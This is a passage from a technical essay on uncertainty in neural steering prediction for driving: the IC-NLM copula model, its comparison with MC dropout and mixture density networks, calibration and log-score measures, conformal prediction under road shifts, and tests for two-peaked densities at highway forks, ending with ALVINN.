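and *z* = *s*(*x*) z̃ then has a variance of 1 for every image. Before the model has learned anything about β, its prediction for any image is therefore a *base-rate forecast*, one that ignores the image and always gives the overall distribution of angles. The rescaling also makes the size of the noise irrelevant, which is why Klein and colleagues simply set its variance to 1.

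### What the copula does

A copula describes how several quantities depend on each other, separately from how each one is distributed. For height and weight, for example, it would describe how often people in the top tenth for height are also in the top tenth for weight, but not what those heights and weights are. In the IC-NLM, the quantities are the steering angles for different images. The copula is "implicit" because it follows from the linear model above and doesn't have to be chosen separately.

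For two images *i* and *j*, the correlation between their scores is

$$R_{ij}=s_i\,s_j\,\psi_i^\top P^{-1}\psi_j .$$

In a simplified model with one feature and a prior variance of 1, if the feature equals 2 for both images, each has *s* = 1/√5, or about 0.45, and their scores have a correlation of 0.8. If the feature is 2 for one image and −2 for the other, the correlation is −0.8.

Suppose the driver in the first image steered at the 90th percentile, a score of 1.28. With a correlation of 0.8, the second image's score has a mean of 0.8 × 1.28 ≈ 1.03 and a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, compared with 0 and 1 without the first image. One recorded angle has moved the prediction for a similar image away from the base rate and narrowed it. The IC-NLM makes the same kind of update using all its training images together.

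Calculating with these correlations directly would be impractical, because the correlation matrix for 43,736 training images has about 1.9 billion entries. Klein and colleagues avoid this matrix by keeping the weights β in the calculation. Given the weights and the prior covariance, the scores are independent, and each is Gaussian with mean *s*ψᵀβ and standard deviation *s*. The computation then grows only linearly with the number of images.

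### The predictive density

For a new image, the model has a centre *m*(*x*) = *s*(*x*) ψ(*x*)ᵀβ̂, where β̂ is the posterior mean of the weights, and a spread *s*(*x*). Its predictive density for the steering angle *y* is

$$\hat p(y\mid x)=p_Y(y)\;\frac{\frac{1}{s(x)}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{z-m(x)}{s(x)}\right)}{\varphi(z)},\qquad z=\Phi^{-1}(F_Y(y)).$$

Here *p_Y* is the overall density of steering angles and φ is the density of a standard Gaussian. The fraction is the factor by which the image raises or lowers *p_Y* at each angle. If *m* = 0 and *s* = 1, the fraction equals 1 everywhere and the forecast is *p_Y*.

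Take an angle at the 90th percentile, so *z* = 1.28, and an image with *m* = 1.0 and *s* = 0.5. The probability of a smaller angle is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.28-1.0}{0.5}\right)=\Phi(0.56)\approx 0.71 .$$

If larger angles mean steering further to the right, the model gives a 29% chance of steering further right than this, compared with a base rate of 10%. The table shows results for the same image at other steering angles.

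| Position of the angle in the overall distribution | Score *z* | Predicted chance of a smaller angle | Density compared with the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th percentile | 0 | 2% | 0.27 times |
| 75th percentile | 0.67 | 26% | 2.0 times |
| 90th percentile | 1.28 | 71% | 3.9 times |
| 99th percentile | 2.33 | 99.6% | 0.89 times |

An assessor can calculate prediction intervals in the same way. The middle 90% of this density runs from a score of 0.18 to 1.82, which corresponds to about the 57th to the 97th percentile of all recorded angles.

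The IC-NLM describes each image's density with two numbers, *m* and *s*. The mixture density network (MDN) that Hoffmann and Klein used for comparison needs 150, three for each of its 50 components. An MDN can approximate practically any density if it has enough components and a large enough network, and Klein and colleagues acknowledge that their method lacks this universal approximation property. The IC-NLM's density is always a single Gaussian in *z*, and the conversion back to angles is the same for every image, so a second peak can only come from the shape of the overall distribution.

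Because of this simplicity, computing the density takes only one pass through the network and a short formula. Hoffmann and Klein count this as an advantage over both MC dropout, which they ran with 1,000 passes per image, and the MDN, which they say needs random samples while driving. The advantage over the MDN is smaller than they suggest, because a mixture of Gaussians also has an explicit density that doesn't require sampling.

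### Ridge and horseshoe priors

Hoffmann and Klein compare two priors for the weights. The *ridge* prior gives all ten weights the same variance,

$$\beta_j\sim N(0,\tau^2),$$

and the model learns τ² from the data. The *horseshoe* prior gives each weight its own scale:

$$\beta_j\sim N(0,\lambda_j^2),\qquad \lambda_j\sim\text{Half-Cauchy}(0,\tau),\qquad \tau\sim\text{Half-Cauchy}(0,1).$$

A half-Cauchy distribution covers only positive values and has a very long tail. Half of its probability lies below its scale τ, but about 6% lies above ten times τ. The prior can therefore hold most weights near zero while leaving a few of them large. (Hoffmann and Klein print τ² as the scale of λⱼ, where Klein and colleagues have τ.)

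The prior helps determine how wide each predictive density is, because its variances appear in the formula for *s*. It should have very little effect on the estimates of β, since the model has 43,736 training frames for ten weights. Suppose there are two features, and two images have the values (3, 0) and (0, 3). With a ridge prior and τ² = 1, both images have *s* = 0.32. With a horseshoe prior and scales of 1 and 0.1, the first still has *s* = 0.32, but the second has *s* = 0.96, so its density is almost as wide as the base rate. The horseshoe lets the model learn which features should narrow the density, and much of its benefit probably comes from this.

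On the cleaned driving data, the horseshoe prior reduced the mean absolute error from 1.34° to 1.29° and the mean squared error from 6.28 to 5.66. Klein and colleagues also measured the average log density at held-out values, where higher is better. For Boston house prices, the horseshoe raised this from the ridge prior's −2.71 to −2.56. The horseshoe doesn't help on every dataset, though. For cholesterol measurements, the ridge prior did marginally better, at −5.05 against −5.07.

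### The comma2k19 recordings

The driving data comes from comma2k19, a public dataset from the company comma.ai. Schäfer, Santana and colleagues (2018) describe it in *A Commute in Data* as 2,019 one-minute recordings, over 33 hours in all, from a 20 km stretch of Highway 280 between San Jose and San Francisco. A Honda Civic and a Toyota RAV4 carried a smartphone-like device that filmed the road at 20 frames per second and logged the steering angle from the car's electronics.

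Schäfer and colleagues intended the dataset mainly for mapping and positioning, so they filmed the same places many times. At 100 km/h, 2,019 minutes would allow about 170 trips along the whole stretch. This repetition is a weakness in a test of steering, because a validation frame can show a bend that is also in the training set. A network that recognises the bend could steer well without having learned much about bends in general. Löwens and colleagues' planner showed how much a system can do with memories of a place.

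Hoffmann and Klein made two versions of the data:

| Version | Training frames | Validation frames | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned | 43,736 | 10,472 | Comparing methods |
| Raw | 355,543 | 155,386 | Mainly comparing computing times |

Hoffmann and Klein made the cleaned version by going through a fifth of the data by hand and removing lane changes and erratic steering. The highway's clear lane markings make it a good place to learn lane keeping. In their 2021 preprint, they wrote that a model trained on the cleaned data could be used directly on real highways. The published paper doesn't repeat this claim, and the experiments give it little support because they are all open-loop tests.

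The raw version still includes lane changes, which are hard to predict from one front image because it doesn't show the route or what is behind the car. Its training and validation frames also have different distributions. This shift is a particular problem for the IC-NLM because the overall distribution of training angles is part of every density it produces. For example, right turns of more than 5° might make up 3% of the training angles but 20% of the angles on a new set of roads. Given an uninformative image from those roads, the model would still assign such a turn a probability of 3%. Hoffmann and Klein say they did not design the model for data unlike its training data.

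### Two ways to fit the model

Fitting the linear model means finding the posterior distribution of the weights and the prior's scales, which total 11 parameters with the ridge prior and 21 with the horseshoe. Klein and colleagues had used a sampling method that changes a few parameters at a time, but on the driving data it explored the posterior too slowly to give reliable results.

Hoffmann and Klein replaced it with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). HMC treats a set of parameter values as the position of a ball on a landscape where more probable values lie lower. It repeatedly gives the ball a random push, follows its path for a while and records where it ends up. The recorded positions form a sample from the posterior, and with enough pushes the method is exact in principle.

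Their faster alternative is variational inference, which replaces sampling with optimisation. It chooses a Gaussian *q* over all the parameters ϑ and adjusts its means, variances and correlations to maximise

$$\mathcal L(q)=\mathbb E_{q}\bigl[\log p(y,\vartheta\mid x)-\log q(\vartheta)\bigr].$$

The larger this value is, the closer *q* is to the true posterior in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Each optimisation step uses 50 random draws to estimate the best direction of change. If the true posterior is not Gaussian, some error remains however long the optimisation runs.

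| Prior and data | HMC | Variational inference |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge, cleaned data | 4 h 14 min | 2 h 21 min |
| Ridge, raw data | 15 h 5 min | 10 h 50 min |
| Horseshoe, cleaned data | 3 d 18 h 24 min | 4 h 7 min |
| Horseshoe, raw data | 11 d 8 h 28 min | 1 d 2 h 16 min |

With the horseshoe prior, variational inference is about 22 times as fast on the cleaned data and 10 times as fast on the raw data. (The paper's text gives 18 and 11, which don't match its table.) This saves three and a half days on the cleaned data and more than ten on the larger raw dataset. With the ridge prior, the speedup is modest on both. Training PilotNet on the cleaned data took another 6.2 hours on a graphics card.

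Variational inference is faster than HMC and seems to lose very little accuracy. With the horseshoe prior, its mean squared error is 5.66, compared with 5.67 for HMC. The posterior means agree closely, but the standard deviations differ, especially with the horseshoe prior. HMC is an imperfect reference for that prior because its samples converged poorly.

Hoffmann and Klein found that the errors in the standard deviations did not carry over to the predictive densities. This offers limited reassurance, because the formula for the density uses only the posterior means and would give almost the same result even if the standard deviations were badly wrong.

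### What the density leaves out

Hoffmann and Klein's main reservation is that the IC-NLM treats only the last layer as uncertain. The rest of PilotNet, which turns 200 × 66 pixels into ten features, has fixed weights. Another training run could produce different features and densities, but the IC-NLM doesn't account for this. If PilotNet gives two scenes the same ten features, their densities are identical, even if only one scene contains a cyclist. Hoffmann and Klein call for research into how much information this loses and suggest building on networks with uncertain weights in every layer.

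The predictive density doesn't even include all the uncertainty in the last layer. In the one-feature example, a full Bayesian calculation gives the score a standard deviation of 1 with no recorded drives, 0.6 after one drive with the same feature value, and 0.45 after ten thousand. The IC-NLM's formula replaces the uncertain weight with its average, so it gives 0.45 in all three cases if the prior variance stays the same. With tens of thousands of frames and only ten weights, the omitted uncertainty should be negligible on familiar roads, but it is what would distinguish a prediction based on many drives from one based on none. The width of the density therefore represents mostly aleatoric uncertainty.

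An unfamiliar image could even receive a narrower density, because *s* in the IC-NLM shrinks as the features move away from zero. If an unusual scene produced a feature value of 10 instead of 2, *s* would fall from 0.45 to 0.10. In an ordinary Bayesian regression, the prediction would instead become less certain. Nothing in the IC-NLM's formula prevents the narrowing, but it need not happen in practice. Hoffmann and Klein show one unknown lane pattern for which the densities are wide.

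Some other limits look easier to fix. The horseshoe prior can leave large weights too large, but a "regularised" version restrains them. PilotNet receives single frames, but Hoffmann and Klein expect the method to work unchanged with networks that take short videos, as long as the output layer has the same form. Predicting a whole sequence of angles would take more work, and they suggest starting from a related model for electricity prices.

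*Implicit Copulas* (2021), an overview of the field, describes a more flexible copula in which the noise in the underlying regression varies with the features. The result is a mixture of Gaussian copulas, which could loosen the link between the size of the features and the width of the density. *Copulas and deep learning* (Coblenz, Grothe and colleagues, 2026) reviews both copulas inside neural networks and neural networks that construct copulas. For driving, the more pressing extension would carry uncertainty from the image-processing layers through to the steering density.

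## Checking a distribution before interpreting it

A second peak in a steering density is worth interpreting only if the model's probabilities roughly match what drivers do. Statisticians call this calibration. They define it in several ways, and a model can satisfy one definition while badly failing another.

### Calibration, coverage and sharpness

Suppose a test set has *n* frames. For frame *i*, the model gives a cumulative distribution F̂ᵢ, where F̂ᵢ(*y*) is the predicted probability that the steering angle is below *y*. The driver's actual steering angle is *yᵢ*.

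*Marginal calibration* means that the average of all the predictive distributions equals the overall distribution of the observed angles:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \hat F_i(y)\;\approx\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1\{y_i\le y\}\quad\text{for every } y .$$

An assessor can check marginal calibration by plotting the average predictive density over a histogram of the recorded steering angles. Hoffmann and Klein point out that a lane-keeping model without marginal calibration may put too much probability on extreme angles that are rare on a highway.

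It is a weak requirement that a model's average predicted density match the distribution of steering angles in the data. Suppose half of the frames show left bends, with steering angles of about −5°, and half show right bends, with angles of about 5°. A model that confuses left with right would be wrong on every frame, but its average density would still have two equal peaks at −5° and 5°, like the data.

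*Probabilistic calibration* would expose that model. It means that outcomes fall below each predicted quantile as often as the forecast implies. For each frame, the assessor computes *uᵢ* = F̂ᵢ(*yᵢ*), the predicted probability of an angle smaller than the one the driver chose, and checks that

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1\{u_i\le p\}\;\approx\;p\quad\text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

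The values *uᵢ* are called probability integral transform (PIT) values, and their histogram should be flat. For the model that confuses left with right, the values would pile up at 0 and 1. *Automatic Miscalibration Diagnosis* (Podsztavek, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) describes how to read the simple shapes. A U shape means the densities are too narrow, a bell shape means they are too wide, and a peak at one edge means they are shifted to one side. The calibration plot, which shows the observed share against *p*, contains the same information in cumulative form.

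At the fork, the best-fitting Gaussian is centred between the branches at 0° and 10°, and its PIT values are all about 0.16 or 0.84. Podsztavek and colleagues found that a network trained on synthetic histograms could detect this kind of problem. Given only the PIT histogram of a one-peaked model, it correctly estimated that the data had two peaks. But forks are so rare on a highway that they would barely affect the histogram for the whole test set, so an assessor should draw a separate histogram for them.

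*Interval coverage* is the share of outcomes that fall inside the model's prediction intervals. The central interval at level 1 − α should satisfy

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1\{\hat F_i^{-1}(\alpha/2)\le y_i\le \hat F_i^{-1}(1-\alpha/2)\}\;\approx\;1-\alpha .$$

The usual plot shows observed minus intended coverage at every level, because one level can be misleading. At the fork, the Gaussian's 90% interval (−3.2° to 13.2°) contains every driver's angle, but its 50% interval (1.6° to 8.4°) contains none. Coverage can also be right when the density is shifted to one side. For example, a 90% interval has exactly 90% coverage if 10% of outcomes fall below it and none fall above it.

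*Sharpness* describes how concentrated the predictive distributions are, whatever the outcomes turn out to be. One measure is the average width of the intervals,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left[\hat F_i^{-1}(1-\alpha/2)-\hat F_i^{-1}(\alpha/2)\right],$$

which an assessor can show as a box plot of the widths. Another is the average entropy, which suits densities with several peaks better. At the fork, an interval has to stretch across the empty space between the branches, whereas entropy depends only on how the probability is spread.

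### The IC-NLM, MC dropout and an MDN compared

Hoffmann and Klein compared the IC-NLM with MC dropout and a mixture density network (MDN) on their 10,472 cleaned validation frames.

| Model | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error | Marginal calibration | Interval coverage | Does error rise with predicted variance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC-NLM, ridge prior | 1.34° | 6.28 | Close | Most accurate | Hardly |
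| IC-NLM, horseshoe prior | 1.29° | 5.66 | Close | Slightly less accurate | Yes, second best |
| MDN | 1.36° | 6.63 | Poor | Slightly less accurate | Yes, best |
| MC dropout | 1.41° | 6.35 | Poor | Unreliable | Hardly |

The method ensures that the IC-NLM is marginally calibrated on the training data, and this calibration also held on the validation frames, where it was not guaranteed. The results for probabilistic calibration are less clear. Hoffmann and Klein's 2021 preprint reported that the IC-NLM was the best calibrated method for both priors. The published paper reports only that it does relatively well at lower confidence levels and that no method is perfectly calibrated.

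MC dropout's intervals may be unreliable because the spread across passes mostly reflects uncertainty about the average angle, not how much drivers differ. Hoffmann and Klein suggest instead that 1,000 passes were too few, but this seems unlikely. With 1,000 samples, an estimated 5% quantile typically has between 4.3% and 5.7% of the distribution below it, which is accurate enough for a coverage plot.

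The last column of the table comes from a plot of the mean squared error on frames whose predicted variance is below a threshold, against that threshold. Suppose a model predicts a variance of 1 for half of the frames and 9 for the other half. If both predictions are right, the mean squared error is 1 on the low-variance frames and 5 on all frames. If the variances are unrelated to the errors, the mean squared error is 5 in both cases and the curve is flat.

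The MDN's curve came closest to the ideal, which is what an engineer would want for a system that hands control back to a person when uncertainty is high. The curves for MC dropout and the ridge IC-NLM showed almost no relation, and Hoffmann and Klein conclude that both methods are "quite overconfident".

The ridge IC-NLM can fit that description even though it had the most accurate coverage of all, because coverage is an average over frames. Suppose steering errors have a standard deviation of 1° on easy frames and 3° on equally many hard ones. An interval of ±3.85° on every frame contains almost all the outcomes on easy frames but only 80% on hard ones, so its overall coverage is 90%. The ridge model's intervals may likewise have the right width on average but not vary with the difficulty of the frame.

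Hoffmann and Klein conclude that the IC-NLM is best overall, except in how its variance relates to error. The ridge prior gives the best coverage, but the horseshoe prior gives the best point predictions and a more useful variance, so no single version has all of these advantages. I would also be wary of small differences, because neighbouring video frames are so alike that 10,472 of them provide much less evidence than 10,472 separate road scenes would.

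### A calibrated forecast that ignores the image

The base-rate forecast is marginally calibrated, because its average is the overall distribution of steering angles. Outcomes also fall below each of its quantiles as often as they should, and its intervals have the right coverage. It passes all of these checks on any test set with the same overall distribution, even though it doesn't use the camera images.

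Kuleshov and Deshpande (2022), in *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation*, also point out that a classifier that always predicts the average rate is calibrated even though it doesn't use its input.

A stricter definition of calibration doesn't solve this. Allen, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees*, describe probabilistic calibration as fairly weak and rank several notions above it. The strongest of these, auto-calibration, requires that among all cases with the same forecast, the outcomes follow that forecast. The base-rate forecast satisfies this too, because every image gets the same forecast and the outcomes across all images follow it.

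Calibration on a chosen group of scenes is more informative. If an assessor labels the frames that show an exit and finds that half of the drivers there leave the highway, a base-rate forecast of 5% is wrong for that group. This check requires labels for every feature the assessor wants to test, so it can't show what the model does with features nobody has labelled.

### The gain in log score

The base-rate forecast is still useful as a standard of comparison. The *gain in log score* measures how much more probability a model gives to the observed actions than the base rate *p_Y* does:

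$$G=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log_2\frac{\hat p(y_i\mid x_i)}{p_Y(y_i)} .$$

The gain is measured in bits per frame, and a gain of one bit means that the model typically gives the driver's action twice its base-rate probability. A model that ignores the image can't have a positive gain on average if *p_Y* is the overall distribution of actions in the test conditions. If *p_Y* comes from roads with fewer turns, even a fixed forecast could have a positive gain.

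On a hypothetical highway, 10% of frames show an exit and half of the drivers at an exit take it, so drivers leave the highway in 5% of all frames. The table compares four forecasts of whether the driver will exit.

| Forecast | Chance of exiting, at exits | Chance of exiting, elsewhere | Average entropy | Average log loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 5% | 5% | 0.286 bits | 0.286 bits | 0 |
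| Recognises exits | 50% | 0% | 0.100 bits | 0.100 bits | 0.186 bits |
| Recognises exits but overestimates | 95% | 0% | 0.029 bits | 0.220 bits | 0.067 bits |
| Nearly certain of straight | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.011 bits | 0.500 bits | −0.213 bits |

The base-rate forecast has an entropy of

$$-0.05\log_2 0.05-0.95\log_2 0.95\approx 0.286\text{ bits}$$

on every frame. The model that recognises exits has an entropy of one bit at an exit, where it gives even odds, and zero elsewhere, which averages 0.1 bits. Both forecasts are calibrated, so their log losses equal their entropies and the gain is 0.286 − 0.1 = 0.186 bits.

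At the exit, the model that detects exits has an uncertainty of one bit, while the forecast that ignores the image has only 0.286 bits. Someone who looked only at that frame and took low uncertainty as a sign of competence would choose the forecast that ignores the image. The model's higher uncertainty is evidence of better perception here, because the model distinguishes frames with two options from frames with one.

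The nearly certain forecast has the lowest entropy in the table and the worst log loss, so sharpness alone is no better a guide than calibration alone. Kuleshov and Deshpande explain why the log loss accounts for both. It splits into the entropy of the outcomes among frames with the same forecast and a penalty for miscalibration. If *q* is the distribution of those outcomes, the expected gain is

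$$G=\underbrace{H(Y)-H(Y\mid \hat F)}_{\text{information in the forecast}}-\underbrace{\mathbb E\left[\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\hat p)\right]}_{\text{miscalibration}} .$$

Here *H* is entropy and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are equal. The model that overestimates exits has the same information as the calibrated one, 0.186 bits, but loses 0.120 bits of it to miscalibration. A low or negative gain therefore doesn't prove that a model ignores the image, because its probabilities may be miscalibrated.

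The gain is meaningful only as an average. The model that recognises exits scores 0.93 bits worse than the base rate when a driver goes straight on at an exit, and 3.32 bits better when the driver takes it. With 1,000 independent frames, the standard error of the average gain would be about 0.024 bits. But frames from one approach to one exit are far from independent, so an assessor should estimate the error by resampling whole drives.

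The gain is easy to compute for the IC-NLM because its density is the base rate multiplied by a factor that depends on the image. The gain in bits is the base-2 logarithm of that factor at the driver's angle, so a factor of 3.9 gives about 2 bits. If every forecast had a spread of *s* = 0.5 on the score scale and the model were calibrated, the average gain would be −log₂ 0.5, or one bit. Hoffmann and Klein's main benchmark does not include log scores, so it does not show how many bits per frame PilotNet gets from the image.

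The log score has a practical drawback. If a driver takes an action to which the model gave zero probability, the loss is infinite. A common alternative is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS),

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(\hat F(a)-\mathbf 1\{a\ge y\}\bigr)^2\,da ,$$

which is in degrees for a steering angle, with lower values better. It is more forgiving, but also less useful for finding peaks. At the fork, it is 2.5° for a forecast that gives half of the probability to each branch and 3.0° for the single broad Gaussian. The log score separates them much more clearly.

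If the model receives only images, a positive gain over the base rate shows that it uses something in them, which might be the exit lane, the sign before it or a familiar bridge. If the model also receives the car's speed and route, the whole gain could come from those, so the fair comparison is with a forecast trained on speed and route alone.

### Recalibration

If a model's probabilities are wrong in a consistent way, engineers can correct them without retraining the network. They run the network on a calibration set it was not trained on and learn a correction from the outcomes.

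*Quantile recalibration* adjusts a model's stated probabilities to match how often outcomes fall within its intervals. In an example from Kuleshov and Deshpande, a model's 90% intervals contain only 50% of outcomes, and its 99% intervals contain 90%. Recalibration therefore relabels the 99% intervals as 90% intervals. It makes the same correction everywhere, so it can't widen the intervals at junctions without also widening those on straight roads.

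Their own method, *distribution recalibration*, can correct the forecast. It summarises each forecast as a few numbers, such as its quantiles, and trains a small second model to predict the distribution of outcomes from them. In the exit example, the second model would learn that drivers take the exit half of the time when the forecast is 95%, and would change the forecast to 50%. This raises the gain from 0.067 to 0.186 bits. The gain can't rise further because the second model receives only the forecast, not the image. For the same reason, recalibration can't turn a base-rate forecast into one that reflects whether an exit is present.

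Recalibration can create misleading peaks. Suppose engineers apply quantile recalibration to a model whose forecasts have one peak, using a calibration set made up mostly of forks in the road. The correction would move probability towards the 16th and 84th percentiles of every forecast, producing two peaks even on a straight road. An assessor should therefore look for multiple peaks in the density before recalibration and check that they are absent where there is only one option.

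Recent driving research mostly applies these methods to the movements of vehicles and pedestrians, not to steering densities. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) compares three corrections for the predicted probability of a lane change. One of them, isotonic regression, fits a non-decreasing step function that maps predicted probabilities to observed frequencies. The corrections did not reduce accuracy, and the paper argues that calibration should be a standard part of deployment.

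Some evidence also suggests that better calibration helps a planner. In *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026), planners succeeded more often when given much better calibrated predictions, though their paths became somewhat longer and slower. Small improvements in calibration made no noticeable difference.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives intervals with guaranteed coverage, whatever model produced the forecast. The basic version, split conformal prediction, works as follows for a steering angle:

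1. Set aside *K* calibration frames that the model has not trained on.
2. For each one, compute a score, such as the distance between the predicted and the driver's angle.
3. For intervals with a target coverage of 1 − δ, take the score ranked ⌈(*K* + 1)(1 − δ)⌉ from the smallest. With 1,000 frames and a target of 90%, this is the 901st.
4. For a new image, use the predicted angle plus or minus that score.

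The new outcome then falls inside the interval with probability at least 1 − δ. This requires the calibration frames and the new frame to be *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Splitting all the frames at random would achieve this.

The coverage guarantee doesn't depend on how good the model is. Conformal prediction could give even the always-straight rule a valid 93% interval of about ±5°. A better model would have a narrower interval, but coverage alone wouldn't distinguish it from the rule.

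With this simple score, the interval is equally wide on every road. *Conformalized quantile regression* instead trains a network to predict a lower and an upper bound for each input, then moves both by an amount learned from the calibration set. *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles* (2026) uses this method to predict how far a vehicle will stray sideways from its intended path.

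In *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026), the uncertainty regions from a deep ensemble and from MC dropout both missed their target coverage of 95%. A conformal correction brought both close to it.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on image classification with 1,000 random calibration sets of 1,000 images each. Coverage averaged 90.1% for a target of 90%, but only 54.7% of the calibration sets reached the target. A stricter version of the method reached the target for 90.4% of the calibration sets, but its prediction sets were slightly larger.

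Coverage can also differ between kinds of road. *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) calibrates separately for lane changes, intersections, roundabouts and normal driving, and gets close to the target coverage. The regions are small in normal driving, while the prediction errors are larger in complex scenes. In one example, the predicted path goes straight while the vehicle turns left. A large enough region around the straight path would contain the turn, but that would not mean the model predicts a left turn as a possible path.

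Allen and colleagues extend conformal prediction to whole distributions. Their method produces a band of cumulative distributions that is guaranteed to contain a calibrated one, again under exchangeability. In one version, the band is thicker when few past cases are similar, so its thickness can measure epistemic uncertainty. They tested the method on temperature forecasts and lengths of stay in intensive care, so its value for driving is still unknown.

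### When the roads change

A car soon meets conditions that differ from those in its calibration set, and the guarantee no longer applies. Using real drives from nuScenes, Long and colleagues calibrated path predictions on straight driving and applied them to turns. Coverage fell to 66.9%, against a target of 90%. In a separate test on photographs with added noise, coverage fell from 87% at the mildest noise level to 50% at the most severe.

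A version that allows for a shift restored coverage on the turns to 90.5%. It assumes that a share ρ of the new data may differ arbitrarily and that the other scores may move by up to η. For a target of 90% and ρ = 0.05, it uses roughly the 95th percentile of the calibration scores instead of the 90th, then adds η. The engineer has to choose ρ and η in advance, and coverage can still fall below the target if the actual shift is larger.

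A shift can also make the regions too large. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) calibrated predictions on nuScenes at speeds below 5 m/s and tested them at higher speeds. Coverage was 99.8% for a target of 90%. The paper presents this as robustness and argues that the guarantee requires only exchangeability, not identical distributions. But exchangeable data always have identical distributions, so the guarantee doesn't cover this test. Coverage that far above the target is also a calibration error, though a safer one than coverage below the target.

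Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts the intervals during use. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026) gives the update as

$$\alpha_{k+1}=\alpha_k+\eta\,(\alpha-e_k),$$

where α is the target miss rate, αₖ is the rate currently used to set the interval, η is here the step size, and *eₖ* is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, each miss lowers αₖ by 0.045, which widens the next interval, and each hit raises it by 0.005. The two balance at one miss for every nine hits.

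This corrects the interval only after misses, and it requires the true outcome. Another car's true path is known a few seconds after the forecast. The true outcome is harder to get for a steering density, because when the model drives there is no human steering angle to compare with the forecast.

*When Environments Shift* (2026) tries to adjust the calibration before any misses occur. Its method measures a property of the surroundings, such as traffic density, uses a diffusion model to generate synthetic data for that value, and calibrates on that data. The evidence so far comes from a simulator.

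Even on unchanged roads, using prediction regions to plan can change the data. If a planner leaves more room because its regions are wide, other drivers may pull into the gap, which they did not do in the calibration recordings. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) addresses this by alternating between driving with the current regions and recalibrating on the new recordings until the regions stop changing.

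## Test scenes in which several manoeuvres are valid

To test what a model recognises at forks and exits, Hoffmann and Klein suggest checking whether its steering density has a separate mode for each valid action. The assessor can overestimate or underestimate what the model recognises unless they make several choices before looking at any densities.

### A procedure for the test

1. Choose forks, exits and junctions on roads that are not in the training data. Hold out whole places, because a new frame of a familiar exit partly tests the model's memory.
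2. List the valid actions at each place from the road layout and the traffic rules, with a range of steering angles for each. For example, staying on the highway might be −2° to 2° and taking the exit 8° to 14°. The people who make this list shouldn't see the model's output.
3. Decide what counts as a mode.
4. Compare the modes with the list, and count both the valid actions that have no mode and the modes that match no valid action.
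5. Repeat the test on matched scenes with the same kind of road, curvature, light and speed, but no exit.

In the first step, the moment matters as well as the place. The network that Xu and colleagues trained predicts how the car will turn over the next third of a second, in which a car at 100 km/h covers about nine metres. Fifty metres before an exit, the drivers who will leave and the drivers who will stay may all be steering straight ahead, so a single peak is correct. A single peak is also correct once the car has turned onto the slip road, because only one action is left. The useful frames are the ones between these two points. At the same speed, a planner's three-second path covers about 83 metres, so its second option should appear much earlier.

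The assessor also needs to know what fraction of drivers took each branch, because a predictive distribution estimates what drivers do, which may differ from what they are allowed to do. If one driver in a hundred takes an exit, even a perfect density has only 1% of its probability on the exit. Places where at least one driver in ten takes each branch are easier to use.

A workable rule for the third step is to count a peak if the region around it holds at least 5% of the probability and the density between it and the next peak falls below half the height of the lower peak. Fixing these thresholds in advance matters more than their exact values, because an assessor might otherwise count a small bump at an exit and ignore the same bump on a straight road. A diffusion planner produces samples, so the assessor must also fix how much to smooth them, because a histogram of 128 samples with very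 narrow bins has many meaningless peaks.

Comparing the forks with the matched scenes shows whether a second peak is related to the exit. Suppose a model shows a peak in the exit's range at 40 of 50 forks and in 5 of 50 matched scenes. The difference is 70 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7 points if the scenes are independent. Another model might show the peak at 40 forks and in 38 matched scenes. It would look just as good on the forks alone, but its second peak would be almost unrelated to the exit.

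If a model receives a route, it should show only one mode at a fork, because the command settles which road to take. The single mode therefore shouldn't count as a failure to recognise the other road. To test whether the model recognises that road, the assessor can change the command and check that the peak moves to the other branch. The assessor can also give the command "take the exit" on a stretch of road without an exit. If the model still shows a peak for turning off, it may be following the command regardless of the road, although such a contradictory input may be unlike anything in its training data. The assessor can also test choices that the route leaves open, such as which side of an obstacle to pass.

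### ALVINN's row of steering units

Researchers noticed two-peaked outputs at forks long before anyone proposed them as a test of perception. ALVINN, a driving network from 1988, had a row of 45 output units, each representing a different curvature of the car's path. The car followed the curvature whose unit had the highest activation. Pomerleau reported that at a fork the network might output "two widely discrepant travel directions", one for each road, which made the steering swing between them.

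A later version had 30 units. For each training image, the target was a smooth "hill" of activation centred on the driver's steering direction. A unit at a distance of *d* units from the centre had the target

$$x=e^{-d^2/10},$$

which is a Gaussian curve with a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.2 units. The hill can be read as a probability density for the correct direction, according to Pomerleau, in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. To drive, the car took the centre of mass of the hill around the most active unit. That gave finer steering than simply choosing a unit, and it meant that a separate second hill had no effect on the steering.

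Averaging does much less damage with this output than with a single steering angle. Suppose half of the drivers at a fork choose one direction and the other half choose one 12 units away. A network trained on squared error learns the average target for each unit, which is about 0.5 at each chosen direction and only about 0.03 halfway between them. The output can therefore have two hills, one for each road, even though every training target had only one. Two hills of equal height would merge if they were less than about 4.5 units apart, so the output for a gentle fork might still have only one.

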